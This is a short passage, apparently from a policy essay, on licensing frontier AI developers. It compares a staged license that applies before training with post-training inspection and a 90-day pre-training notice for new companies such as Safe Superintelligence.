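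The license would still matter for newcomers. Under a statute of this kind, an inspector might not visit a company like Safe Superintelligence until after it had trained a dangerous model, and would then have to prove a breach. A staged license would apply before that training began. A legislature more worried about competition could give up that protection and instead require new companies to notify the agency 90 days before their first covered training run, which would leave time for one inspection.
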